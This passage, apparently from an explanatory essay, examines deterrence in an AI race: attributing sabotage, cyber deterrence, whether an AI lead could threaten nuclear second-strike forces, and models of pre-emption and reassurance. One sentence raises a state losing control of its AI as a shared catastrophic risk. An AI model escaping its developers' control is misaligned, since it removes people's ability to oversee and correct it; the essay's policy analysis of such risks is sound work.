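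*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models how this uncertainty affects deterrence. Several potential attackers each decide whether to attack a defender. The defender sees imperfect evidence about whether an attack happened and who did it, then decides whether to retaliate. It wants to punish the guilty state but would be worse off if it punished an innocent one.

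Baliga and colleagues' main finding is that aggression by one state encourages others to be aggressive. A state that attacks more often becomes a likelier suspect whenever an attack occurs, which makes every other state less suspect. The others then have less retaliation to fear, so they become more aggressive too.

In this invented example, states A and B attack equally often, and the evidence points to the real attacker 80% of the time. The defender retaliates only if it is at least 70% sure who attacked. When the evidence points to B, the defender is 80% sure that B attacked, so it retaliates. If A starts to attack three times as often as B, and the defender knows this, the same evidence makes the defender only 57% sure, so it holds back. B can then attack without fear of retaliation, although B's methods and the defender's ability to investigate have not changed.

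Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always blames Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity. NSI (2019) published slides concluding that a defender should direct retaliation at the adversaries it can most easily deter, not the most aggressive ones. Threats of retaliation are of little use against a state that will attack regardless of the consequences.

Better evidence can weaken deterrence. Suppose the defender is 80% sure in every case and retaliates each time. A new technique then lets it sort the cases into two equal groups, one where it is 95% sure and one where it is 65% sure, and it now retaliates only in the first. This spares many innocent states, but a guilty state that used to face retaliation every time the evidence pointed to it escapes about 41% of the time. Baliga and colleagues find that deterrence can suffer in this way if the defender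 pursues too much certainty. It can also suffer if the defender detects more of the attacks that are hard to attribute. Fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence.

False alarms would be common in an AI race. Training a large model is complicated and can go wrong without sabotage. A government that already expects sabotage may blame a rival for a faulty component or a programmer's mistake. If it retaliates, the rival will see the attack as unprovoked and may respond in kind.

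Uncertainty about the cause of the damage helps a saboteur that only wants to delay a project, because the victim may blame an accident. But if the saboteur wants to deter the victim from continuing, the victim must know that it was attacked and expect more attacks, so a well-hidden attack is a poor warning. The attacker could claim responsibility privately, but that brings back the risk of retaliation that secrecy had removed.

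Defenders face a similar choice about how much to announce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of an American strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI a significant policy gap. It suggests that the government commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals a model's weights or attacks AI infrastructure. A detailed, largely classified plan would guide officials, and a shorter, vaguer public statement would warn adversaries.

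According to Baliga and colleagues, a defender benefits from committing to a strategy, but it shouldn't necessarily promise more retaliation after every kind of evidence. A vague public statement gives up some of the benefit of commitment, because a plan can't deter an adversary that hasn't seen it, but it leaves the government free to wait when the evidence is weak.

A defender can also advertise its ability to hit back. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) found in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* that unclear signals about this ability can sometimes deter an attacker, even when the defender can't be certain who attacked and the attacker can't check the signal.

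### Could an AI lead expose a rival's nuclear weapons?

Bombing looks so dangerous in the earlier example because the victim could start a war, and China and the United States could destroy each other's cities. The calculation would change completely if AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined whether advances in AI will really make this possible in a 2025 article for *Foreign Affairs*, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Rodriguez's summary of the interview quotes them as saying that a state whose AI undermined nuclear deterrence might be able to threaten and dominate its adversaries as no other state could.

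Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Military planners have long studied "counterforce" attacks, which aim at the enemy's nuclear weapons. A successful attack could start and end a war within hours, because the victim would have nothing left to retaliate with. AI might help an attacker find hidden launchers by combining information from many sensors, hit them more accurately, and intercept the missiles that survived. These capabilities correspond to several hurdles on Wohlstetter's list.

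Such an attack would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a state has 100 hidden launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.9% for each launcher. If the success rate stays at 99% but the attacker also has a missile shield with a 50% chance of stopping each surviving missile, the chance that nothing gets through rises to only about 61%, assuming one missile per launcher.

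In practice, failures to destroy individual submarines may not be independent, because one mistaken assumption about how submarines behave could cause an attack to miss all of them. The attacker also can't rehearse the operation against a real enemy, so it would have to risk retaliation against its cities based on an estimate.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think it is far from obvious that AGI would defeat a nuclear arsenal. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues more generally that AGI might identify the best available plan of attack, but the plan would still be a gamble. It gives the example of the German invasion of France in 1940, when the Allies could have cut off and encircled the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner and moved their forces towards the Ardennes. The paper considers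 cyber operations the most likely exception, since AI could be much better than people at finding software flaws.

This exception matters because a state's launch orders travel through computers and communications equipment. An attacker wouldn't have to find any submarines if a cyberattack could stop orders from reaching them. But governments can isolate these systems and prepare other ways to send orders, some of which an attacker might not know about.

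In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers other responses by the threatened state, which could build more nuclear weapons, negotiate treaties or attack the AI on which the threat depends, including its supply chain and data centres. A larger arsenal would directly counter better targeting. If the state had 1,000 launchers instead of 100, an attacker with a 99.9% chance of destroying each one would have only about a 37% chance of destroying them all.

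*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable a successful nuclear first strike would have to be before it was worth attempting:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the cost of attempting it. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, an attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 1,020 when π is 50%, but only 122 when it is 90% and about 20 when it is 99%. A state may therefore be deterred for decades while its targeting improves, and then decide that even a modest prize is worth an attack.

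A state that sees its rival approaching this point has a reason to act before its own weapons become useless. It might attack the rival's AI project or plan to launch its missiles at the first sign of an incoming attack, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. It would have the same reason to act if it overestimated the rival's AI. Doubt about what AI can do could restrain a state considering a first strike, as hidden stockpiles restrained the leaders in the rocket game, but it frightens a state that has to guess whether its submarines are still safe.

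*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches an even more pessimistic conclusion about the race to AGI itself. In its model, "pre-emption" means going for AGI before the rival does, and the state that comes second can't credibly retaliate because the leader dominates it completely. A state that stays out of the race suffers just as much if the other loses control of its AI, so the danger of an AI disaster doesn't deter either side, and each might as well try to get there first.

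This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of complete dominance. If the second state still has working nuclear weapons, it can retaliate after the leader reaches AGI, and if it can sabotage the project, it can also act earlier. Stokes's doubts about how easily AGI would turn into power also count against the assumption. If dominance took several years to build, the second state would have more options, but also more time to consider an attack.

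The leader could try to make its rival less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at how the United States might reassure countries that fear it will use powerful AI to gain a permanent advantage over them. Possible measures include diplomacy, training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, using hardware to prevent the development of certain capabilities, and changing who can authorise the military use of AI. These measures would reduce E, the loss that makes sabotage attractive, without exposing the leader's data centres to attack.

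Rivals would need a way to verify restrictions on each other's AI models. A published document can describe how an American model should behave, but it doesn't prove that the military lacks another version without the same restrictions. Inspectors could check more if they had access to the chips and the people running them, but that access would also help a saboteur.
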